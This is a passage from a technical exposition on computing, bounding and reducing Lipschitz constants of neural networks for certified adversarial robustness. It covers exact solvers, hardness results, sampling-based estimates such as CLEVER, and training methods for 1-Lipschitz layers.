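The solver maximizes the dual norm of the gradient. For the ∞-norm on inputs, the dual norm is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, and for the 1-norm it is the largest absolute entry. A mixed-integer program can encode both of these but not Euclidean length, so a bound for the 2-norm has to be converted from a bound for another norm. On the running network, LipMIP returns 1 for the 1-norm. Multiplying this by √2, the conversion factor for two inputs, happens to give the exact constant for the 2-norm.

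For a network with several scores, LipMIP can compute one constant that covers the differences between all pairs of scores, so ten classes need one run instead of 45. The norm that Jordan and Dimakis use for this also measures each score on its own, so the constant can be too large when all scores change together. For the scores 2x + 5 and 2x + 3 from the abstention example, the constant is 2 instead of 0.

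### Why stopping early is safe

For the running network in the ∞-norm, LipMIP maximizes a1 + a2 + a3 over the box where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The solver first lets the binary variables take any value from 0 to 1. At x1 = 0, the inequalities then allow a1 = a2 = 10/11, and with a3 = 1 the bound is 2.818.

The solver now splits the problem into two cases. If a1 = 0, the sum is at most 2. If a1 = 1, then x1 ≥ 0.1, but the relaxed inequalities still allow a2 = 9/11, so the bound stays at 2.818. Splitting this case on a2 shows that a2 = 1 is impossible and that a2 = 0 gives at most 2. The constant is therefore 2.

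At every stage, the true maximum lies in one of the remaining cases, so the largest of their bounds is a certified upper bound. Stopping after the first split gives 2.818, which is loose but valid. The solver also reports the steepest gradient found so far, which is only a lower bound because it is the gradient at one particular input.

The 2020 tests took little time, but the networks were small. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 neurons that distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. The standard deviation was 70 seconds, so some networks took much longer than others. The average was 39 seconds for networks with ten inputs and 70 hidden neurons, trained on artificial data. Jordan and Dimakis doubt that the method will scale to massive image classifiers. They see its main use as providing exact values for checking faster methods. In one of their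 experiments, for instance, the errors of other estimates grew during training, so those estimates were not a reliable guide to how training had changed the constant.

### Branching without a general solver

LipBaB, a 2021 method by Bhowmick and colleagues, searches the activation patterns with its own branch-and-bound procedure. It takes a set of patterns in which some neurons are fixed and others undecided, and bounds the norm of every Jacobian the set allows. If the bound is too loose, it splits the set by fixing another neuron as on in one subset and off in the other. Because it bounds the matrix norm directly, it works for any p-norm, including the 2-norm.

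This approach needs only one split to prove the tight bound for the running network. With all three neurons undecided, the gradient could be as large as (2, 1), which has length √5. If we fix the first neuron as on, then x1 > 0.1 and the second neuron must be off. If we fix the first neuron as off, only the second can add to the slope in x1. In both cases the gradient is at most (1, 1), so L ≤ √2. In the LipMIP example, the solver needed two splits because it kept the neuron ranges it had computed for the whole box.

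We can also bound the gradient without splitting. FastLip (Weng et al., 2018) passes ranges forwards and then backwards through the network. For the running network over the same box, it leaves all three neurons undecided and gives a bound of 3 in the ∞-norm. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi et al.) replaces the ranges with linear bounds, which preserve more of the relations between neurons.

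The difficult step is again multiplying an undecided gate a by a value y. Since a lies between 0 and 1, the product lies between 0 and y. Plotted against y, the possible products form the same two triangles that ITNE encloses between straight lines when it tracks differences between two runs. Shi and co-authors can tighten their bounds further with branch and bound, and the result is valid no matter when the calculation stops.

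### When a bound over a box is global

All of these methods can work over a box of inputs. The result is a global bound for an application if the box contains every input the network can receive, including perturbed ones. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the box of all such images is enough. A system can clip inputs to the box, which never increases the distance between two inputs. A box that extends 0.1 in each direction around one image, as in the tests on ones and sevens, gives only a local constant.

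Large boxes are harder because they leave more neurons undecided. In the small boxes around digits, LipMIP's relaxation without any splitting took 0.2 seconds and overestimated the constant by 39%, while FastLip took 0.002 seconds and overestimated it by 63%. When Jordan and Dimakis tested networks with ten inputs over the box of all inputs from 0 to 1, the errors were 362% and 388%, respectively. The networks also differed, so box size may not explain the whole increase.

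Even when the inputs have no limits, it is enough to search a box that reaches into every region. The box from −1 to 1 does this for the running network, so the value found there holds on the whole plane. For networks with one hidden layer and rational weights, Froese and colleagues give a box size that is always sufficient, but the number of binary digits needed to write it grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Such large boxes make the relaxation almost useless. For the running network, widening the box to run from −1,000 to 1,000 raises the bound before splitting from 2.818 to 2.9998.

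### How hard the problem is

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption known as P ≠ NP. Complexity results for the Lipschitz constant differ in which quantities can grow and how accurate the answer must be.

| Year | Layers of weights | Inputs | Norm | What is hard |
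|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2 | Any number | 2-norm | The exact value |
| 2020 | 3 | Any number | 1-norm and ∞-norm | An approximation within a factor almost proportional to the number of inputs |
| 2025 | 3 | Any number | Every p-norm | An approximation within any factor |
| 2026 | 2 | Few | Every p-norm | The exact value, in time whose exponent does not grow with the number of inputs |
| 2026 | 3 | Few | Every p-norm | An approximation within any factor, with the same limit on time |
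| June 2026 | Any number | 1 | Absolute value | An approximation within a factor below 22/21 |
| September 2026 | Any number | 1 | Absolute value | An approximation within any factor |

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* proved the 2018 result for two-layer networks by reduction from a quadratic optimization problem on the corners of a cube, where each corner corresponds to an activation pattern. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) gives a construction that is easier to follow. It studies optimization problems that some controllers solve at every step, but its argument also works for a ReLU network.

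They start from MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. To turn a connected graph into a network, we give each edge a direction, an input and each vertex a neuron. The neuron adds the inputs of the edges that leave its vertex and subtracts those of the edges that arrive. The output is the sum of all the neurons. For a triangle, this gives

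f(x1, x2, x3) = ReLU(x1 − x3) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x3 − x2).

The slope of f in the input of an edge is 1 or −1 if exactly one of the neurons at its ends is on. It is 0 if both are off, or if both are on, because their contributions then cancel. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between vertices that are on and vertices that are off. Every division of the vertices into two non-empty groups occurs as an activation pattern, so L² is the size of the largest cut. For the triangle, L² is 2, because the gradient is (1, 0, −1) when only the first neuron is on, and no division of a triangle cuts more than two edges.

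A fast algorithm for L would thus solve MAX-CUT, which is NP-hard. Even approximating the largest cut within a factor below 17/16 is NP-hard, so approximating L within a factor below √(17/16), or about 1.03, is also NP-hard.

Jordan and Dimakis used a graph problem that is even harder to approximate, finding the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. For each vertex, their three-layer network has an input and a neuron that turns on only when that input is close to 1 and the inputs of all neighbouring vertices are close to −1, so the neurons of neighbouring vertices are never on together. Each neuron that is on adds exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so the Lipschitz constant for the ∞-norm equals the size of the largest such set.

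A shorter argument shows that approximating L within any factor is NP-hard. Froese and co-authors had shown in 2025 that it is NP-hard to decide whether the output of a two-layer network without biases is ever positive. We add one more ReLU after the output of such a network. If the original output is never positive, the new network is zero everywhere and L = 0. Otherwise the new network is zero at the origin and positive somewhere else, so L > 0. An approximation within any factor would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether the original output is ever positive.

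Enumeration takes polynomial time if the number of inputs and layers is fixed, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs. An algorithm would be much faster if each extra input only multiplied its running time by a constant. With ten inputs and a network description of size N = 1,000, a running time of 2^10 · N² is about a billion steps, while N^10 is 10^30. Froese and colleagues proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, so such an algorithm is very unlikely to exist. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, so enumeration is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

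**One input.** Depth can make the problem hard even when the input is a single number. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function

g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(2x − 1)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and applying it n times gives 2^n straight pieces. Twenty such layers, with 40 neurons in total, produce more than a million pieces. Li and colleagues use each piece to represent one way of setting n variables to true or false, and reduce the problem of satisfying as many logical conditions as possible to finding the steepest slope. The September 2026 result of Froese and colleagues is stronger, because it excludes approximation within any factor.

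The constant can be easier to compute when every weight after the first layer is nonnegative, which makes the network a convex function. Froese and colleagues show how to compute it for the 1-norm with two linear programs per input. For the ∞-norm, their method needs 2^d linear programs for d inputs, which is practical for ten inputs but not for 784. The triangle network is also convex, so this restriction does not make the constant easy to compute for the 2-norm.

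### What hardness does not imply for trained networks

Assuming P ≠ NP, these results imply that no fast algorithm succeeds on every network. The proofs use networks that encode graph or logic problems, and they don't show that training produces such networks. LipMIP usually took a minute or two on test networks with 60 hidden neurons, even though these had about 10^18 conceivable activation patterns. But no theorem guarantees that the constant is easy to compute for trained networks, and a few successes on small networks are weak evidence about large ones.

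Certified upper bounds remain valid despite the hardness of approximation, but a fast method must be very loose on some networks. The any-factor result implies that any polynomial-time method that always returns a valid upper bound must return a positive number for some network whose output never changes. Otherwise it would distinguish constant networks from all others, which is NP-hard. A user can still get a tight bound for a particular network and confirm that it is tight by finding a slope close to it.

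A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is much easier to check than an upper bound. One input where the gradient has size 5 is enough to prove that the constant is at least 5, but to prove that it is at most 5, we have to rule out a steeper gradient everywhere. Jordan and Dimakis show that deciding whether an upper bound holds is coNP-complete, so for some networks even the shortest proof is probably too long to write down.

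The growth rate may not matter for a fixed small network. A controller with five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons has at most 2,369,936 regions, which is few enough to enumerate. With six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 10^38 regions. The actual number may be far smaller, but the only way to determine it is to run the search.

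## Measuring how loose a bound is

When the exact Lipschitz constant L takes too long to compute, we can still limit how far a certified upper bound lies above it. Any slope that the network actually reaches is an attained lower bound on L. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute a certified upper bound U.
2. Search for the steepest attained slope ℓ. This can be the size of the gradient at one input, or the change in output between two inputs divided by their distance.
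3. Report U, ℓ and the ratio U/ℓ.

The true looseness is U/L. Since ℓ is at most L, U/ℓ is at least U/L. A U/ℓ of 1.1 therefore means the bound is at most 10% too high. A U/ℓ of 1,000 is harder to interpret, because the bound may be loose or the search may have missed the steep slopes.

Suppose LipSDP gives a bound of √5 for the running network, and all our sampled inputs have x2 below 0. The steepest slope in the sample, ℓ, is 1, so the ratio is 2.236. If we add one sample from the upper right region, the bound stays the same but ℓ rises to √2, so the ratio falls to 1.581, which is the true looseness.

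Proving that a bound is loose requires a smaller certified bound, which no search can provide. For the running network, LipSDP certifies a bound of √5, so the product bound √6 is at least 9.5% too high.

### What looseness costs in certified radius

The table shows what each constant gives for the running network in the 2-norm. The network assigns class A if the score is positive and class B otherwise. Its score is 2.9 at (3, −1) and 1.9 at (1, 1).

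| Constant used | Value | Value divided by L | Radius at (3, −1) | Radius at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | √6 ≈ 2.449 | 1.732 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| LipSDP | √5 ≈ 2.236 | 1.581 | 1.30 | 0.85 |
| Exact constant | √2 ≈ 1.414 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Sampled slope, all samples with x2 < 0 | 1 | 0.707 | 2.90, unproved | 1.90, false |
| True distance to class B | | | 2.90 | 1.35 |

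At (3, −1) the product bound certifies only 41% of the true distance. Replacing √6 with the exact constant, √2, raises the share to 71%. The rest of the shortfall comes from using one constant for the whole plane. That constant includes the slope of the third neuron, which is off all the way from (3, −1) to the nearest class-B input, (0.1, −1). At (1, 1) the third neuron is on, so the exact constant certifies almost the whole distance. Nearly all of the product bound's shortfall there comes from its looseness.

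A tighter global bound can recover only the part of the shortfall caused by looseness. A local constant may recover more, but at (3, −1) it does not. Within distance 1 of this input the slope is 1, but a calculation that covers only those inputs cannot certify a radius above 1. Any larger ball contains inputs with x2 above 0, where the slope is √2, so the radius is again at most 2.05. Turning on the third neuron raises the score and moves the input away from class B, but the certified radius does not reflect this because the Lipschitz constant measures only the size of a change.

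The sampled slope happens to give the right radius at (3, −1), although it gives a false one at (1, 1).

### Searching for steep slopes

If the network is smooth, as with tanh activations, we can start at some input and follow the direction in which the size of the gradient grows fastest. Luo and colleagues used this kind of search to check their constants for activation functions. It fails for ReLU networks because, as *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* points out, the size of the gradient is constant within each linear region, so the search has no direction to follow.

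Leino and colleagues avoid this problem by searching over pairs of inputs. They maximize

|m(x) − m(y)| / ‖x − y‖,

where m is the score of the class predicted at x minus the score of a rival class. They started from 100 random pairs of test images, took 7,500 steps of Adam (a common variant of gradient ascent) from each pair, and kept the largest value.

The running example shows why a search needs several starting points. The slope between the points (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) is 1, and a search that starts there can increase it to √2 by moving the first point to the right and the second to the left. The slope between (1, −1) and (0.5, −1) is also 1, but no small movement of either point increases it, so a search that starts there stops immediately.

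Searching over pairs also avoids the false gradients that software can return at kinks, because it uses only the network's outputs. But the two inputs must not be too close together. In single precision, a computer stores numbers near 10 in steps of about 0.000001. If two inputs are only 0.000001 apart, rounding the outputs can by itself produce a slope of about 1.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, report that the largest gradient at a fixed set of data points gave a better estimate of the Lipschitz constant than the steepest slope between those points. The slope between two distant points averages the slopes along the segment that joins them, so a short steep stretch has little effect on it.

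### Why random sampling finds little in high dimension

Suppose the inputs fill a ball and the steep slopes occur only in a smaller ball with half the radius. With two inputs, the smaller ball takes up a quarter of the area, so a few random samples will probably hit it. With the 784 inputs of a digit image, it takes up only 2^−784, or about 10^−236, of the volume, so random samples will almost certainly miss it. Steep regions in real networks may have shapes that are easier to hit, but a random sample can't show whether they do.

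A weak search for the steepest slope can make a bound look much looser than it is, even for a network with only two inputs. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* compared several searches on such a network with ten layers. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts worse points, found a slope of 5.77. The steepest slope at the data points was 10.04, and a grid search over the plane found 17.1. The product bound was 19,248, which is 3,336 times the annealing result but only 1,126 times the grid result. Grid searches are practical only up to about five inputs.

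A search can also use earlier samples to choose where to sample next. In 2025, Nazarov and colleagues divided the domain into boxes and gave each a score that combines the steepest slope found there with a bonus for few samples or widely varying slopes. The method takes its next sample from the box with the highest score and occasionally cuts such a box in half along its longest side. With 60,000 samples on small networks, it found steeper slopes than uniform sampling. On networks with layers of 64 neurons, 50,000 samples gave values close to the exact ones from LipMIP. LipMIP could check only networks with up to three hidden layers within the 60-second limit, while the sampling method handled eleven.

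The advantage may not carry over to images. In the experiment with 60,000 samples, the waiting time between cuts doubled after every cut, so at most 15 cuts were possible. A 784-dimensional box would need far more cuts to become small in every direction.

### CLEVER and the attempt to extrapolate

CLEVER tries to estimate the steepest slope that the samples missed. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, based it on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. If the distribution of such maxima settles down at all after suitable rescaling, it belongs to one of three families. They chose the reverse Weibull family because it has a finite upper end a:

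G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a,

where G(y) is the probability that the maximum is at most y. To score the robustness of an image x against a rival class, CLEVER does the following:

1. Draw 1,024 random inputs within distance 5 of x and record the largest gradient of m, the gap between the two class scores.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a, b and c to the 500 maxima and use a as the local Lipschitz constant of m.
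4. Return m(x)/a, or 5 if that is smaller.

This takes 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class, which is feasible even for large photograph classifiers. Weng and colleagues tested the fit statistically, and the reverse Weibull distribution passed for nearly every image. However, the test compares the curve only with the observed maxima, so it cannot detect a steep region that none of the samples hit.

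Weng and colleagues also compared the scores with the sizes of successful attacks. The score was larger than the attack's perturbation for up to 25% of the images on the photograph classifier Inception-v3, and for at most 4% on two other classifiers. For these images, an adversarial example lies within the distance that the score implies is safe. The excess was fairly small, according to Weng and colleagues, so the score may still be useful for comparing networks, but it can't serve as a certificate, which must be correct for every image.

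Goodfellow objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), he constructed a counterexample by rounding the inputs of a fragile network to closely spaced values. The rounded network is about as easy to fool as the original, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER treats it as constant. Because CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, he then replaced the jumps between values with very steep ramps.

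The ramps can be so narrow that any given number of samples is likely to miss them. If a network has one input and the ramps take up one part in 100 million of each step, there is a 99.5% chance that all 512,000 samples miss them, even though the staircase is 100 million times as steep there as the identity function it approximates. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect, for example when a sigmoid neuron saturates and its gradient becomes exactly zero. Goodfellow stressed that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user cannot tell a robust network from a failed measurement.

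Later that year, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes its input. If a designer has added a staircase function, they can treat it as the identity function when computing gradients. CLEVER also uses the class scores before softmax, which avoids saturation at the output. They tested this on a 121-layer photograph classifier after reducing each colour channel from 8 bits to 3. Against the runner-up class, the average score fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the masked gradients no longer made the network look more robust.

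This answers the objection for masking that the designer knows about, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. His point about silent failures still holds. The corrected score also describes a slightly different network. Reducing a channel to 3 bits turns level 31 into 0 but leaves level 32 unchanged. A change of one level in the image can therefore change the input of the remaining network by 32 levels, and a gradient that treats the rounding as the identity function does not reflect this jump. Weng and colleagues also propose a version of CLEVER based on curvature, but it too estimates the largest curvature from samples.

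### Gaps measured on trained networks

The measurements below compare product bounds in the 2-norm with the steepest slopes found. Leino and colleagues computed their upper bounds by running power iteration to convergence, so these bounds may be very slightly too low. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and Tiny-ImageNet contains slightly larger photographs in more classes.

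| Source | Network | Upper bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues | MNIST, ordinary training | 54,000 | 140 | 390 |
| | MNIST, trained for a small bound | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 12 million | 1,100 | 11,000 |
| | CIFAR-10, trained for a small bound | 15.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 |
| | Tiny-ImageNet, ordinary training | 22 million | 360 | 61,000 |
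| | Tiny-ImageNet, trained for a small bound | 12.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* | Two inputs, 4 layers | 33.0 | 6.56 | 5.0 |
| | Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |
| | MNIST, 10 convolutional layers | 4.5 million | 107.8 | 42,000 |
| Khromov and Singh | Two inputs, three classes | 389.1 | 144.2 | 2.7 |

In the networks with two inputs, the steepest slope less than tripled between four and ten layers, while the product bound grew almost 600-fold. The ratio of the bound to the slope rose by an average factor of about 2.5 per added layer, which is not far from the factor of π that the same paper derived for its idealised random layers. The paper gives no lower bound for AlexNet and leaves open whether the product bound is close to the true constant.

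On the photographs, training a network for a small bound makes the ratio thousands of times smaller. The ratios for these networks still rise as the number of inputs grows from 784 for MNIST to 12,288 for Tiny-ImageNet. Leino and colleagues warn that the search for a lower bound also gets harder in higher dimensions, so some of the apparent looseness may come from lower bounds that are too low. They also used fewer power iterations when training on the larger images, which may have left those bounds looser.

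The same experiments show how far a single global constant can exceed the slopes near individual images. Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope near each of 100 test images and averaged the results. For the specially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average was 3.7, about a third of the steepest slope found anywhere. The product bound was at most 1.4 times too high, so a local constant would probably improve this network's certified radii more than a tighter global bound. For the ordinary network, the steepest slope was about 11 times the local average, but the product bound was up to 11,000 times too high.

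They also estimated that tightening the global bound from 15.8 to 11.0 would raise the specially trained network's certified robust accuracy from 58% to 64%. The 64% is not guaranteed, because the true constant may be above 11.0, but it is roughly the most that any global bound could certify without retraining the network.

**Searching only near the data.** Khromov and Singh's network with two inputs and three classes is an easy case for this search. The steepest gradient at a training point was 135.8, and a million samples spread over the whole domain raised the maximum only to 144.2. The slopes were steepest at the boundaries between classes, which were close to the training points.

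For ResNet50, a 50-layer photograph classifier, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the largest gradient at 200,000 training images. Khromov and Singh then tested whether gradients might be much larger at nearby inputs, using a related 18-layer network. They took the 1,000 images with the largest gradients and mixed them to make a million new images. The gradients at the new images were larger, but by less than a factor of two.

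They conclude that the effective Lipschitz constant, their term for the constant on the data and its surroundings, is much closer to the lower bound than to the product bound. The evidence is good, but a global guarantee also has to cover inputs unlike any mixture of training images. On the convolutional digit network with ten layers, for example, annealing found a slope of 107.8, nearly three times the steepest slope at the data points. A factor of three would hardly affect a gap of 40 orders of magnitude, but nobody has searched the whole input space of ResNet50.

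Even a search over all 1.2 million training images would require computing a 1,000 × 150,528 Jacobian for each image. Khromov and Singh estimate that this would take almost as much compute as training the network. For a vision transformer, they report only lower bounds because standard attention has no finite product bound.

They also say that the two bounds drift apart during training. In their experiments on small one-dimensional signals, the difference between the bounds grew, but the ratio of the upper bound to the lower stayed nearly constant or fell. With hidden layers of 256 neurons, training raised the lower bound 63-fold and the upper bound 66-fold, so the ratio hardly changed. With 65,536 neurons, the lower bound rose 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold, so the ratio fell to a quarter of its initial value.

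A small ratio does not guarantee useful certificates. Leino and colleagues also trained MNIST networks with ReLUs instead of MinMax, an activation that sorts pairs of values. The ReLU network had the tighter bound, 3.2 against an attained slope of 3.0. But at a radius of 1.58, its certified robust accuracy was at most 51.9%, compared with 62.8% for the MinMax network.

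## Training networks whose cheap bound is small and useful

Tightening the bound on an ordinary trained network seldom gives useful certificates, because the network itself is steep. Leino and colleagues found a slope of 1,100 in their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Certifying the usual test radius for these photographs, 36/255 ≈ 0.141, with a global bound therefore takes a margin of at least 155. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image that an ordinary 56-layer network classifies with a margin of 10.2. The class changes at a distance of about 0.07, so no method could correctly certify a radius of 0.141 for that image.

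The next table shows how much training changes this. Leino and colleagues trained each network once normally and once for certification, then attacked both versions with PGD, which follows the gradient to search for a perturbation that causes a misclassification. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, and the radii are in the 2-norm.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
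|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.2 | 96.9 | 0.0 |
| | For certification | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Ordinary | 99.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |
| | For certification | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
| | For certification | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Ordinary | 35.9 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| | For certification | 35.5 | 32.3 | 22.4 |

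The true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, even a perfect verifier could certify at most 31.9% of images. The ordinary digit network at radius 0.3 is an exception, since up to 96.9% of its images may be robust and a better bound could in principle certify them.

Scaling down a network's scores shrinks the bound and the margins by the same factor, so a small bound is not useful by itself. Training has to increase the margins relative to the bound. Most methods fix the bound at 1 by using only 1-Lipschitz layers, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and train with a loss that favors large margins.

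### From penalties to orthogonal layers

The oldest approach adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and co-authors introduced in 2017, use

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

for each weight matrix W, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. This is zero exactly when all singular values of W are 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on the penalty alone changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so that 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, then 0.975. In training, though, the penalty competes with the classification loss. The matrix only gets close to the target, and the engineer still has to bound its norm afterwards.

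Spectral normalization (Miyato et al., 2018) divides W by its spectral norm, which sets the largest singular value to 1 but leaves the others below 1. The first weight matrix of the running network has singular values √2 and 1, which become 1 and 0.707. Ten layers like this could shrink a change in the weaker direction to 3% of its length, while the product bound stays at 1. If the norm is estimated by power iteration, the estimate approaches the true value from below, so the divided matrix can have a norm slightly above 1.

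Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so they don't stretch some directions more than others. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal and has norm exactly 1, which equals the product of their norms. A mismatch between the directions that successive layers stretch most therefore no longer loosens the product bound, and the activations are the only remaining cause of looseness.

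To keep W orthogonal during training, we can let the optimizer change a free matrix θ and compute W from it with a fixed formula. The Cayley transform is

A = θ − θᵀ, W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For example, θ = [[3, 2], [1.5, 7]] gives A = [[0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0]], and then

W = [[1, −0.5], [0.5, 1]] · [[0.8, −0.4], [0.4, 0.8]] = [[0.6, −0.8], [0.8, 0.6]].

The columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so W is a rotation, by about 53 degrees. The diagonal entries 3 and 7 cancel in A and have no effect. If the upper right entry of A is a, the angle is 2·arctan(a), which is always less than a half turn. Luo and colleagues point out that the transform cannot produce any orthogonal matrix with the eigenvalue −1, which excludes the half turn and all reflections.

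Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use reflections instead. Their BRO layer computes

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

from a free matrix V. The single column V = (1, 2) gives [[0.6, −0.8], [−0.8, −0.6]], which the Cayley transform cannot reach. A BRO matrix is always symmetric, so one BRO layer cannot produce the rotation above, but two in a row can. V may have far fewer columns than W, which saves time and memory.

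A third formula takes the matrix exponential of A, I + A + A²/2 + …, which software has to truncate. In our example, stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix with norm 1.0078. The norms of twenty such layers multiply to 1.17, so a certificate computed with a bound of 1 would overstate every radius by 17%. Lai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such layers can violate their bound.

All three formulas extend to convolutions. The Cayley and BRO layers take a Fourier transform and apply their formulas to the small matrix at each frequency, which makes training computationally demanding. In one comparison by Lai and colleagues, memory could hold 12 BRO layers but only 6 Cayley layers.

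### Residual layers from the LipSDP inequality

Bounding the two branches of a residual block separately gives a poor result, and LipSDP's inequality for ReLUs gives a much better one. The SLL layer, which Araujo and co-authors introduced in 2023, turns this into a design rule. It computes

h(x) = x − 2V D⁻¹ ReLU(Vᵀx + b),

where V is free and D is a diagonal matrix. Each entry of D is the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of VᵀV.

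To see that h is 1-Lipschitz, suppose the input changes by u and the ReLU outputs change by a, and write c = D⁻¹a. Then

‖u‖² − ‖u − 2Vc‖² = 4cᵀVᵀu − 4cᵀVᵀVc ≥ 4cᵀDc − 4cᵀVᵀVc ≥ 0.

The first inequality is a sum of the ReLU inequalities a_i((Vᵀu)_i − a_i) ≥ 0, each weighted by 1/D_i. The second holds because the entries of D are large enough that D − VᵀV has no negative eigenvalues. The output therefore never changes by more than the input, whatever V is.

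With V = 1 and b = 0, the layer is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but adding the bounds of its two branches gives 1 + 2 = 3.

### Moving along the orthogonal matrices

A formula such as the Cayley transform adds work to every training step, because the software must evaluate it and differentiate through it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by starting with an orthogonal W and changing it only in ways that keep it orthogonal. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W and α is the learning rate, the basic update is

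W ← W·exp(−αA), with A = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2.

Since Aᵀ = −A, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. The steps are small in large networks, so a few terms of the series are enough. Errors still build up, so once per epoch the program replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the step that makes the exponent satisfy Aᵀ = −A, so an implementation should follow the formula above instead.

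According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet found such an update for convolution kernels. Standard attention can't replace convolution here because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. LipNeXt instead shifts some channels of the image by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Shifting preserves length because it only rearranges values.

Hu and colleagues justify this choice with a theorem: if the image wraps around at its edges, a single-channel convolution preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. They do not state that the kernel must also be small compared with the image, a condition that is met in practice. Without it, the theorem can fail. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (1/3, −2/3, −2/3) also preserves length.

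### Losses that reward margin

A 1-Lipschitz network certifies an image at radius ε if the score of the correct class exceeds every other score by more than √2·ε. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, does not include this threshold. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore added √2·ε times the network's Lipschitz bound to every wrong score during training, so that the correct score has to exceed the others by the required margin.

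Prach and Lampert (2022) added a temperature t. Their loss subtracts an offset m from the correct score, divides all scores by t, takes the cross-entropy and multiplies it by t. For two classes, this is

t · ln(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

Suppose we want a radius of 0.5, so that m = √2 · 0.5 ≈ 0.707. An image with M = 0.4 is on the correct side of the boundary but not certified, and its loss at t = 0.1 is 0.31. An image with M = 1.2 is certified. Its loss is 0.0007 at t = 0.1 but 0.48 at t = 1, so training at a higher temperature keeps increasing margins that are already large enough. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

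Leino and colleagues train the abstaining classifier directly with ordinary cross-entropy, treating ⊥ as an extra class that is never correct. The score of ⊥ contains the product bound, so the optimizer can reduce the loss by raising the margin or lowering the bound, and no layer needs a fixed Lipschitz constant. They got better results from a loss that combines an accuracy term with a penalty on the difference between the class probabilities with and without ⊥.

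*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) penalizes the Lipschitz constant only along directions in which the classifier is vulnerable. The method needs a bound for each pair of classes, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Ten classes have 45 pairs, and 1,000 classes have 499,500.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot give every image a large margin. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their margins add up to at most √2·d, because the difference between the two class scores changes by at most √2 per unit of distance. Margin spent on one image may therefore be unavailable to its neighbours. An earlier loss simply rewarded more margin on every correctly classified image. Lai and colleagues replaced it with logit annealing,

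−T(1 − p)^β · ln p,

where p is the probability of the correct class after applying an offset and a temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β removes most of the loss from images that are already safe. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss and one with p = 0.99 keeps a ten-thousandth.

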